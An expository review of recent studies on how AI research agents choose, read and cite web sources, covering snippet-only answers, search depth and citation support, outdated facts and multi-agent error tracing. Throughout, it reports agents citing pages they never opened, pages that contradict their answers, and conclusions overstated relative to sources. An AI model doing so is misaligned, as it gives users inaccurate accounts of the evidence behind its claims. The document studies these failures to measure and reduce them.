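Vykopal and colleagues tested chat assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. Only 0.7–2.3% of the cited sources with a credibility rating were non-credible, but 3.5–15% of the conversations cited at least one disinformation source. For GPT-5, 0.4% of rated sources were non-credible with reasoning mode on, compared with 2.2% with it off. These percentages exclude unrated sites, and a new or obscure content farm is unlikely to have a rating.

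### Authority, relevance and layout

Some systems do appear to select for authority. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score 3,996 pages that 12 systems returned or cited for 100 questions. GPT-5's sources scored highest on six of the eight measures, including website authority and author accountability. The search tool Gensee found highly relevant pages but did worse on authority. The researchers appear to have tuned and tested the scoring model on the same 45 hand-graded pages, and one of the researchers is affiliated with Gensee, which came third overall.

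A preference for authoritative sources only helps if the model can tell which sources really are authoritative. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people and things, with each fact attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. The sources had no track record, so the models were judging them by the type of source each name suggested. Repeating a fact from a less credible source could reverse the preference, which fits the preference for repeated evidence in DeepHalluBench. But in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, repetition added little, perhaps because no page directly contradicted the false conclusion.

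Layout can also affect which of two equally good sources an agent cites. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had a GPT-5.4 agent research 129 everyday questions and saved everything it retrieved. They then picked 113 pairs of pages, each pair from the same search and supporting the same fact. For each pair, they rewrote one page twice, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same. They put each version back into the saved material and had the model write the final answer again. They also swapped the order of the two pages.

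The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84), from a base of about 2.7. The other page in the pair lost almost no citations. It is unclear whether structure makes a page more likely to be cited at all, because the estimated gain of 4.5 percentage points has an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. The wording also differed slightly between the versions, so the headings and lists may not explain the whole effect.

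A page's position in the search results affected whether the agent cited it much less than the raw citation rates suggest. In the original runs, the agent cited 85.1% of pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Moving a page above its partner raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and did not raise it in a second set of 56 pairs. The agent probably cited top pages more often because they were better or more relevant. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that rank hardly affected the adoption of false conclusions.

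Selvam and Ghosh's experiment shows that a source can get more citations for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, so the number of citations a page gets is a poor guide to its quality. They used pairs in which both pages supported the fact, so the experiment doesn't show that good formatting makes a model treat a false page as true.

### How much of the error comes from bad pages

Nobody has traced the false claims in a large set of reports back to false pages, so an estimate has to combine figures from different studies. Vykopal and colleagues found that 0.7% of Perplexity's sources overall were non-credible, and Dong and colleagues found that content farms and similar sites made up 4.3% of search results. Suppose that the share of poor pages an agent uses lies between these two figures, that the agent takes its claims evenly from all its pages, and, as a guess, that half of what it takes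 from a poor page is false. Between 0.35% and 2.2% of all claims would then be false because of a poor page.

In DeepHalluBench, the best agent fabricated or misattributed 21.7% of its claims. At that rate, poor pages would account for roughly 2–9% of all flawed claims. If everything the agent took from those pages were false, the share would rise to only about a sixth. The share could be larger on ordinary questions, because DeepHalluBench used unusually hard ones.

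The share could also be much larger among false claims, since many fabricated or misattributed claims are true. OpenAI reported that about 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were false when it could browse the web. If research reports had the same rate, the low estimate of 0.35% would account for almost half of all false claims, and the high estimate would exceed the total.

These estimates leave out errors on reputable pages, such as outdated figures and misleading press releases. Agents cite far more reputable pages than content farms, so these errors could outnumber those from poor pages. The error rate of the AI-written pages that agents cite is also unknown, as is how well commercial research agents filter out bad pages before the model reads them. To measure the total directly, auditors would have to check claims that the cited pages support against independent records.

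## Answers written from search results without opening the page

An agent can also get a fact wrong because it never opens the right page, even when that page is available. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, give an example from GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. They told Luna that the date was August 8, 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, got 18 results and opened none. It answered yes and cited an article on PayPal's own site. The article was out of date because Enrique Lores had become CEO on March 1.

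Luna had limited its search to paypal.com and included "Alex Chriss CEO" in the query, which would favour older pages that give him that title.

### Facts that changed after training

To find out how common such errors are, Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers reported for the models tested. The facts cover drug labels (62), company finances (52), athletes' transfers (47), deaths (43), changes in senior company officers (13) and the classification of chemicals (8). Each has an old value, which a model may remember, and a current value, which it must look up or guess. Without search, Luna guessed correctly on 24 of the 103 open questions it answered.

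In the "deployed" run, Luna used OpenAI's own web search. It searched every time, so any failure came after the decision to search. In the "frozen" run, Luna and six configurations of open-weight models worked from saved results. Whatever the query, every search for a given fact returned the same ten results, and the models could open pages or look for words in them. The researchers made sure the page with the current answer was always among the ten, inserting it for 62 of the 223 facts in this run.

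Some prompts asked an open question, such as which club Bernardo Silva plays for. Others asked the model to check a claim that gave either the old or the current value, or to find the one outdated line in a short fact sheet. Most prompts required a fixed answer line that allowed "cannot verify". In a test without search, requiring this line lowered Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 percentage points, so the study probably understates how often Luna makes such errors in ordinary use.

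### When a citation counts as unfaithful

Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the answer. Wallat and colleagues use the term for a citation to a page that played no part in producing the answer, even if the page supports the answer. "Contradicted citation" is a clearer name for what Walters and colleagues count.

Their rules make it hard for a citation to fail. Software decides the clear cases, and a language model may pass a citation but never fail one. A person reads every citation before it counts as contradicted. A citation doesn't automatically fail when the page doesn't mention the matter, so the measure misses many unsupported claims. It also checks the model's answer only against the page, so the PayPal citation passes if the article calls Chriss the CEO, even if he isn't.

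### How often the models opened nothing

The table shows how often each model answered without opening a page, how many of its answers contained a contradicted citation, and its accuracy on open questions (excluding "cannot verify").

| Model | Opened no page | Contradicted citations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, deployed | 53.6% | 2.6% | 93.5% |
| Luna, frozen | 9.9% | 1.0% | 91.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 1.8% | 94.4% |
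| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 3.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 3.7% | 95.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.6% | 4.9% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 56.5% | 6.4% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 9.4% | 85.8% |

With identical search results, the share of answers written without opening a page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0% across configurations. The most contradicted citations came from the three configurations that opened pages least often. But gpt-oss-120b almost always opened a page and still had more contradicted citations than Luna or GLM.

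Luna went from 9.9% with the saved results to 53.6% with OpenAI's search. One possible reason is that OpenAI's tool returned an average of 23 results per search instead of ten, so Luna had more text to answer from. The count may also have missed some opened pages. OpenAI's documentation lists opening a page as a separate action in the tool's log, but *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that counting only these actions would miss about three quarters of the pages opened, because many come back inside the results of other calls. If Walters and colleagues counted only the logged actions, 53.6% is too high.

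Luna read less with OpenAI's search than with the saved results, but it wasn't less accurate overall. On claim checks, it was right 97.5% of the time with OpenAI's search and 89.6% with the saved results. Reading may not explain this gap, because a better query could also bring better results with OpenAI's search.

### Reading depth and errors

Pooling the seven frozen configurations, Walters and colleagues compared answers by reading depth:

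| | No page opened | Page opened, but not cited | Opened page cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated answers | 6.4% (87 of 1,366) | 1.7% (17 of 990) | 1.3% (8 of 632) |
| Contradicted citations | 6.4% (62 of 962) | 1.6% (11 of 683) | 2.3% (29 of 1,258) |

Errors were several times as common when the model opened no pages. This is an association, and part of it comes from which models and questions fall in each column. Qwen and Gemma wrote most of the answers in the first column, and Qwen makes more mistakes anyway. Even on facts that had not changed, 4.0% of Qwen's answers included a contradicted citation.

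The gap also depends on the subject. When the open-weight models answered sports questions without opening a page, 53 of 262 answers were outdated, compared with 1 of 48 when they cited a page they had opened. Excluding sports lowers the pooled rate from 6.4% to 3.1% for answers written without opening a page, and from 1.3% to 1.2% for answers that cite an opened page.

The snippets help explain why sports was so difficult. For 72% of the transfers, at least one snippet named the player's new club, and for 70% at least one named the old club. A model that reads only snippets will often see both clubs, with little evidence of which is current. Drug labels pose a different problem. Only 8% of the new clauses appeared in any snippet, so a model has to open the label to find the rest.

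On open questions that asked for a source, the cited page contradicted 27 of the 33 outdated answers, but only 6 of the 694 current ones. So when the model gave an outdated answer, it usually cited a page that would have corrected it. It may have remembered the old answer and added a link that looked relevant, or copied the answer from an old snippet of a page that had since changed.

### Putting the page in the prompt

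In a causal test, Walters and colleagues gave the models 50 false claims that a footballer or basketball player still played for a former club. With the search results and tools, Gemma accepted 14 of the 50. When the researchers instead put the player's current Wikipedia page in the prompt, it accepted none. Errors fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50 for gpt-oss-20b, and from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49 for Qwen.

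So having the page's text in the context can prevent these errors. The test doesn't quite show that opening the page would have prevented them, because the Wikipedia page replaced the whole list of results, including any snippets that named the old club. Gemma's 14 failures are also weak evidence that not opening the page caused the errors, because Gemma never opened a page in this test and still rejected the other 36 claims from snippets.

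Unread pages alone don't explain Qwen's errors. It accepted only 1 of the 50 false claims with no evidence, but more when given either the search results or the Wikipedia page. A player's Wikipedia page also lists former clubs, and a small model may take the mention of a club as confirmation. Asking Qwen for sources didn't help either, as it then accepted 12 of 49 claims with the page in the prompt.

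The researchers also tested whether models lose track of the question while they read. They reran 157 fact-sheet checks that models had failed, this time repeating the full question after each page the model opened. The models got 41 of them right, though some might have succeeded on a second attempt without the repeated question. Gemma got only 1 of its 22 right.

### The old and new answers inside the model

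Some errors remain even with the page in the prompt, so Walters and colleagues looked inside three open-weight models as they answered. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last layer scores every possible next word fragment. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the numbers at an earlier layer into such scores, as if the model had to answer at that point. They checked their results with a related technique, the Jacobian lens.

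Each test used two prompts about a player who had changed clubs. Both contained a fact sheet that named the old club and asked which club the player plays for. One also included the player's current Wikipedia page. If $s$ is a club's score at a given layer, the effect of adding the page is

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=s(\text{new}\mid\text{page})-s(\text{new}\mid\text{no page})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{old}}=s(\text{old}\mid\text{page})-s(\text{old}\mid\text{no page})$$

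For example, Anthony Gordon had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. At layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, and the model answered "Barcelona".

Qwen gave the new club for 40 players and repeated the old one for 13. Even in the 13 failures, the page raised the new club's score by an average of 3.42 over the upper third of the layers, compared with 9.46 in the successes, and lowered the old club's score by 2.41, compared with 7.39. In the typical failure, the new club was ahead at the start of the upper layers, and the old club overtook it in the last few. The same crossover occurred in gpt-oss-20b. In Gemma, the old club's score rose first and stayed ahead, but that pattern is based on only nine failures.

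These readings suggest that the models took in the new information but still answered with the old. The researchers only observed the layers and didn't alter them to see whether the answer changed, so the readings don't establish the mechanism. The scores are also approximate, because they track only the first fragments of the distinctive words in a club's name, and in a third to a half of replies the model began with some other fragment. Near the final layer, the readings matched the model's actual answer about 85% of the time.

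This test also doesn't isolate memory, because the prompt includes the claim that the player belongs to the old club. The model could be repeating either that claim or what it learned in training. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors? (2026)* found that a wrong hint in the prompt raised the share of answers naming the hinted candidate from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that gave the hinted answer, eight had retrieved the right page and only three had opened it. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that gave the hinted answer had retrieved it.

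The PayPal question has the same problem because it names Chriss. Models sometimes gave the old answer to the open questions, which don't mention it, but they could have taken it from an old snippet. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers have to keep the remembered answer out of the prompt and put a different one in the retrieved document.

### What research agents open when they write long reports

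Luna ran only 1.58 searches per prompt in the deployed run, and each question concerned a single fact or a short fact sheet. A research agent writing a long report runs many more searches and might read more carefully, but it also has many more claims to support, so it might put less effort into each.

Singha Roy and colleagues looked at long reports written by agents and counted how many of the cited links the agents had opened. Each range below spans the results from four sets of research questions.

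| Agent | Cited links opened |
|---|---|
| QUEST | 29–74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16–30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9–19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1–3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2–2.3% |
| DR Tulu | 0–0.5% |

"Opened" means something different for each developer's tools. When QUEST, an open-source agent, visits a page, a second model reads it and passes on only an extract, so QUEST's high figure overstates how much it reads. The Claude figures may understate how much Claude reads. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, the content of search results comes back encrypted, so outsiders can't see how much of a page Claude receives from the search alone.

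The evidence is clearer for Luna, which worked almost entirely from snippets with a median length of 585 characters, roughly 100 words. On one set of questions, 45 of its 65 reports cited no page that it had opened. OpenAI's tool allows this because it cites links from the search results by default.

ChatGPT shows a similar reliance on search results in everyday chats. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 310 ChatGPT users. When ChatGPT searched, it received about 43 links per prompt and cited about four, and 95% of the cited links came from the search results. The study didn't measure how many of the cited links ChatGPT opened. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) speculates that requiring agents to cite only pages they have visited might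 also prevent some invented links.

An agent can correctly cite a page it hasn't opened if the snippet contains the claim, and a long enough snippet may be all it needs. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight agents on 830 hard questions. Depending on the model, the median run included 14–33 searches but only one to three page openings. Snippets filled 66–85% of the context, and opened pages only 2–16%. The best agent still answered 74.1% of the questions correctly. But these snippets could be up to 512 tokens (fragments of words) long, several times the length of Luna's.

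Being able to open documents did help in an earlier experiment on the same benchmark. In *BrowseComp-Plus (2025)*, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could read whole documents instead of only their first 512 tokens. It read fewer than two documents in full per question. It also searched slightly more, so reading may not account for the whole gain. Qwen3-32B rarely opened full documents and gained little.

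Accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of how well a long report represents its sources. A snippet of the Eastmere utility's report might include the 12 percent fall in water use but cut off before a sentence about an unusually wet second summer. An agent that never opens the report could then attribute the whole fall to the meters.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether reading prevents overstatements of this kind. They had Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports on 61 questions with the full text of the cited documents in the context and web search off. In some versions they also told the models to state the conditions under which a result held, to report disagreements between sources, and to avoid conclusions stronger than the evidence. A language model then judged which of the main conclusions were materially overstated:

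| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The full documents alone removed about a fifth of the overstatement. Adding the instructions removed about half of the rest, which suggests that the models had often failed to use qualifications in text they had been given. The judge scored overstatement but not invention, so the experiment can't show how many fabricated claims would disappear if agents opened every page they cite.

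## More searching and less accurate citations: the search-depth experiment

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tested whether agents make fewer errors when they can search and read more. They varied how many tool calls (searches and page openings) an agent could make before it wrote its report. With more tool calls, the pages the agent cited supported fewer of its claims.

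### Three checks on each citation

A program first splits the report into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citations. If a link comes at the end of a passage, the program also pairs it with every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation. Each pair then goes through three yes-or-no checks.

The first check is whether the link works. In the second, a language model reads up to 5,000 characters of the page, roughly 800 words, and decides whether it covers the same topic as the sentence. In the third, a language model decides whether the page supports the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The pair fails if the page contradicts them or doesn't mention them, or if the judge is uncertain. The researchers reviewed 50–100 of these judgements by hand to adjust the judge, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

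The link in the Eastmere sentence would pass only the first two checks if the utility's report discussed household water use but didn't include the 12 percent fall.

### Working links, relevant pages, missing facts

Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models as research agents, with these results:

| Model | Reports with valid citations | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
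| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
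| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts in only 39–77% of pairs. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page will therefore usually find nothing obviously wrong. The three open-weight models often failed to produce a cited report, so their scores come from very few reports.

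The paper describes 130 questions, but the percentages in the first column don't fit that number. For example, no whole number of reports out of 130 gives 83.3% or 96.7%. Every figure in the column fits 30 questions per model.

Onweller and colleagues also argue that models that cite more are less accurate. They contrast GPT-5 Mini, which had 1,272 cited passages and 38.9% support, with Claude Opus 4.5, which cited more selectively. But they don't give a count for every model, so the relationship is hard to check. They place Google's models between OpenAI's and Anthropic's, yet average support is lower for Google's two models (46.9%) than for OpenAI's four (49.9%). Models from different companies also differ in many ways besides how often they cite. Comparing each model with itself at different search depths avoids that problem.

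### From 2 tool calls to 150

For this test, the researchers set a limit on tool calls and ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at seven different limits:

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4: link works | GPT-5.4: relevant | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Opus 4.6: link works | Opus 4.6: relevant | Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
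| 10 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 98.5% | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 98.6% | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 35.5% | 100.0% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

The abstract reports an average drop of about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points. Support fell by 61.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 points for Opus 4.6, which are declines of 79% and 28% relative to where each model started.

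GPT-5.4's accuracy fell 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 points between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150. Opus 4.6's accuracy declined more evenly and changed little after 50 calls.

The paper doesn't report the number of questions at each depth, but the percentages imply a minimum number of sentence–citation pairs. For GPT-5.4 at 10 calls, the smallest number of pairs that gives both 99.0% and 45.9% is 98 (97/98 and 45/98). At 2 calls, the minimum is 14 pairs for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Opus 4.6. At greater depths, it ranges from 43 to 142 for GPT-5.4 and from 13 to 49 for Opus 4.6.

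The true samples may be several times larger. If they aren't, the 80.0% for Opus 4.6 at 2 calls means four pairs out of five, with a 95% interval from 28% to 99%, and chance could explain its whole decline. GPT-5.4's decline is too large to be chance, at least if the pairs are independent, but they may come from very few reports. In the main comparison, GPT-5.4 had 2,159 pairs, or about 72 per report if it answered 30 questions. At that rate, 98 pairs would come from one or two reports, and one unusually difficult question could distort the result.

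GPT-5.4's results also differ between the two experiments. In the main comparison, where the leading models made 73–211 tool calls, the pages it cited supported the facts in 47.7% of pairs. In the depth test, the figure was 17–37% at limits of 70–150 calls. Something other than the number of calls must differ between the experiments, perhaps the questions.

### Competition for attention

Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model with more pages in its context has more trouble keeping the facts and their sources straight. They call this attention dilution. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text when it writes the next fragment of a word. It gives each fragment $i$ in the context a score $s_i$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

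$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the fragment the model needs scores 5 points higher than every other fragment, it gets 13% of the weight when there are 1,000 others, but only 0.15% when there are 100,000. Real models run many of these calculations in parallel and can learn to produce larger score gaps, so the dilution isn't necessarily this severe.

With too many pages, the model might overlook the passage it needs and fall back on memory, or it might find the right fact but confuse its source, for example by giving Eastmere a figure from a page about another town's smart meters. Nearly every page the agent retrieved is about smart meters, so in both cases the link would probably still work and the page would still be relevant, which is the pattern in the table.

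### Finding a fact in a long text

The classic evidence that models overlook text comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023). According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), the researchers moved the document containing an answer to different positions among others that didn't contain the answer. Models answered best when that document was near the beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle.

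The pattern changed with later models and longer texts. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the test with up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with facts near the end of the input. In long inputs, many did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. The preference for early evidence in DeepHalluBench is different because it concerns when in a run the agent found a passage.

Newer models rarely fail to recall a fact from a text unless the text is very long. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, about an invented book. When the text was up to 64,000 tokens long, they recalled 98–100% of the facts. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku's score ranged from 38% to 87%, depending on the format of the text.

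This makes it doubtful that overlooked passages explain GPT-5.4's drop between 2 and 10 tool calls. Ten calls would exceed 64,000 tokens only if they averaged more than about 6,400 tokens each, and Onweller and colleagues don't report how much text the calls returned.

A model can also find the right passage and still fail to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, padded 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant essays. Llama-3.1-8B could still copy the relevant text exactly for 970 of them, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Padding with blank space also reduced accuracy on many tasks. The effect was less consistent in larger models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems, while Gemini gained 6.

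### Matching facts to documents

To cite a fact, a model must identify which document it came from, which is harder for models than recalling the fact. In *Ref-Long*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences about a penguin counting stars into essays of about 1,000 tokens each. The model had to list every essay in which the penguin counted a given number of stars. In the hardest version, GPT-4o's lists were exactly right 85% of the time with 8 essays, 43% with 16 and 19% with 24. On a sample of 50 tasks with 24 essays, people got 92% right and GPT-4o got 14%.

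Part of this decline comes from the scoring, since one wrong essay makes the whole list count as wrong. But if GPT-4o had judged each essay as reliably as before, its score would have fallen from 85% with 8 essays to about 61% with 24 ($0.85^3$). It actually scored 19%, so it also became less reliable on each essay.

A more recent test separates answers from citations. In Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, models answered questions about PDFs and marked the part of the page that contained the evidence. Some questions came with one document. Others came with several, only one of which was needed:

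| Model | Answer score, one document | Answer score, several | Evidence cited, one document | Evidence cited, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | 88.0 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3 | 86.0 | 49.5 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 35.9 | 25.7 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 82.9 | 82.6 | 35.8 | 18.1 |

Three of these models answered about as well with extra documents but cited less of the necessary evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited as much as before, so the problem isn't inevitable. But the two groups contain different questions, so the extra documents may not explain the whole difference. Having to mark the right part of a page is also a stricter standard than having to link to the right page.

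In both tests, more documents usually meant more text. *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. The researchers started with questions that each came with 20 Wikipedia excerpts, two to four of which were needed for the answer. They removed some of the unneeded excerpts and lengthened the rest with text from the same articles, keeping the total length and the position of the evidence about the same. Most models scored 5–10% higher with fewer documents, but Qwen2 was unaffected. When the researchers used random excerpts instead of related ones, the larger models did better with more documents. This suggests that similar pages lower accuracy more than a large number of pages does. A deep search on one topic collects many similar pages. However, the study measured the accuracy of answers, not citations, and its models date from 2024.

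Long contexts can also lead models to make things up. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested open-weight models with questions about people, things or details missing from the documents they were given. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens invented answers more often than they did at 32,000, but the increase ranged from less than one percentage point for a small Qwen3 model to 62 points for GLM 4.6. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 7 of 26 models improved. Roig lengthened the context by adding documents, so the experiment can't separate the effect of context length from the effect of the number of documents.

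Searching more does help with questions that have short answers. The search agent in *DeepDive* (2025) became steadily more accurate as its limit on tool calls rose. Such an agent only has to find one answer, while writing a report requires matching dozens of facts to their pages. Even for short answers, returning less text per search can be better. *CORE* (2026) describes a system that puts only the most relevant snippets into the context. The system answered more accurately than two other research agents while returning far less text per search than one of them.

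### Longer reports and stacked links

An agent that searches more may also write a different report. In *FS-Researcher*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5 agent research ten questions in 3, 5 or 10 rounds. Going from 3 rounds to 10 raised the average number of searches from 29 to 66. The reports grew from 21,306 to 29,245 characters, the number of cited sources doubled from 18.5 to 37.1, and the writing became denser.

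If the same happened in Onweller and colleagues' experiment, the claims in the deeper runs were harder to support. A page that supports "water use fell" may not support "water use fell 12 percent in two years". Longer reports might also be less accurate for reasons unrelated to the context, and testing that would require an experiment on length itself.

The way GPT-5 places its links could matter even more. Zhu, Xu and colleagues noticed that it tends to stack several citations at the end of a paragraph, and they blame this for its lower citation accuracy in their system (60%, against 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5). Onweller and colleagues' program would penalise this habit heavily. If a paragraph has four sentences and ends with three links, and each sentence takes its facts from one of the linked pages, the program pairs every sentence with every link. Only four of the 12 pairs pass the fact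 check, so the score is 33%, although every sentence has a source that supports it. All 12 pairs would pass the checks for working links and relevance.

If an agent with more pages attaches more links to each sentence, its support score would fall even without additional errors. This could also explain why GPT-5.4's score fell further than Opus 4.6's. Onweller and colleagues don't report the number of links per sentence at each search depth, so the size of this effect is unknown.

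### What the model and the judge could see

A deeper run could also leave the model with less of each page, if the agent's software divides a limited context among more sources. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) measured how the length of these excerpts affected a small model that wrote cited briefs on 63 topics. The sources supported 45% of the model's cited claims when it received 400 characters of each retrieved source, and 58% when it received 1,500. The citations improved even though the context was longer, so a deep search could lower accuracy by shortening each excerpt even if the total amount of text does no harm.

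The judge may have had a similar limitation. The paper gives the 5,000-character limit for the relevance check but doesn't specify whether it also applied to the fact check. If it did, the judge would have rejected correct claims taken from further down a page. This would have lowered the scores at every depth, but it would explain the decline only if agents that searched more also took more facts from later parts of pages.

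Judges also make the opposite mistake of accepting citations that don't support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could detect faulty citations in legal texts. The models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case, but in court opinions they caught only 36.5–60.6% of the hardest errors, where the citation pointed to the wrong passage of the right case. They often accepted a passage because it was on the same topic. A judge with this weakness would overstate how often citations support their claims, perhaps most in deep runs, where nearly all the pages are on topic.

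### Keeping the report fixed

An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning the model the same report each time and changing only its context. For each of 50 topics, researchers would prepare 40 specific questions, each answered on a known page. The model would answer every question in one sentence with one link. This would keep the report's length, number of claims and level of detail nearly constant, and prevent the model from attaching several links to one claim.

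The model would first write with only the pages that contain the answers. It would then write the same report in each of these conditions:

| Change to the context | Explanation that a fall in support would favour |
|---|---|
| Add 200 pages on the same topic | Too much text, or confusion between similar pages |
| Add the same amount of text on unrelated topics | Too much text |
| Keep the original pages but show only an extract of each | Too little of each page |

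If related pages lowered support more than unrelated text did, the difference would measure confusion between similar pages. The judge would need to read every cited page in full, and the researchers would need to calculate uncertainty across topics, because claims in the same report aren't independent. The researchers should also shuffle the pages so that page order doesn't affect the result.

If support stayed the same in all the conditions, the decline in Onweller and colleagues' experiment would more likely have come from the reports themselves or from the scoring. Rescoring their original reports could test whether the scoring was responsible. The judge would see the whole page and pass a sentence if any of its links supported it.

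## Merging several documents into one statement: tracing errors between agents

When several agents share the research, a sentence in the final report may be a summary of a summary, and any of the agents may have introduced an error. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors in three such systems to the agent that introduced them. The systems were Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems in May 2026 on DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of research tasks.

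### Searchers, researchers and orchestrators

All three systems have the same basic roles. After a search engine finds pages, a searcher condenses them into extracts or summaries. A researcher turns these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. AI-Q also has a planner that writes the outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the report one chapter at a time before the orchestrator edits it.

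The searchers differ in how many pages they summarise at once, which makes it possible to compare condensing one document with condensing several. In MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, a language model summarises one page at a time. AI-Q uses a commercial search service, Tavily, which returns extracts from the top three pages for each query and a short answer that summarises all three.

### Testing each agent against its own input

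Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with the input that agent received, whereas a typical citation audit compares the finished sentence with the cited page. Suppose a researcher's note reads "Eastmere: down 12% after meters" and cites the utility's annual report. If the orchestrator writes that water use fell 12 percent "in two years", the sentence fails, even if the annual report gives that period, because the note does not. If the note is wrong and the orchestrator repeats it accurately, only the researcher fails.

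GPT-5 mini does the checking. It copies out every input passage that supports the sentence and decides whether the passages together support all of it. It then repeats the check without the passages that have no citation, and finally with only those passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. The type of error depends on where the support runs out:

| Error type | What the agent did | Example |
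|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something its input does not fully support | Added "in two years" |
| Uncited input reliance | Relied on a passage that had no citation | Took the 12 percent from a note with no source |
| Uncited output | Relied on cited passages but gave no citation | Dropped the link to the annual report |
| Insufficient citations | Cited something, but not every source the sentence needs | Took the figure from the annual report and the period from a newspaper, but linked only the newspaper |

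A hallucination in this sense isn't always a fabricated claim, because a page that another agent retrieved may still support it.

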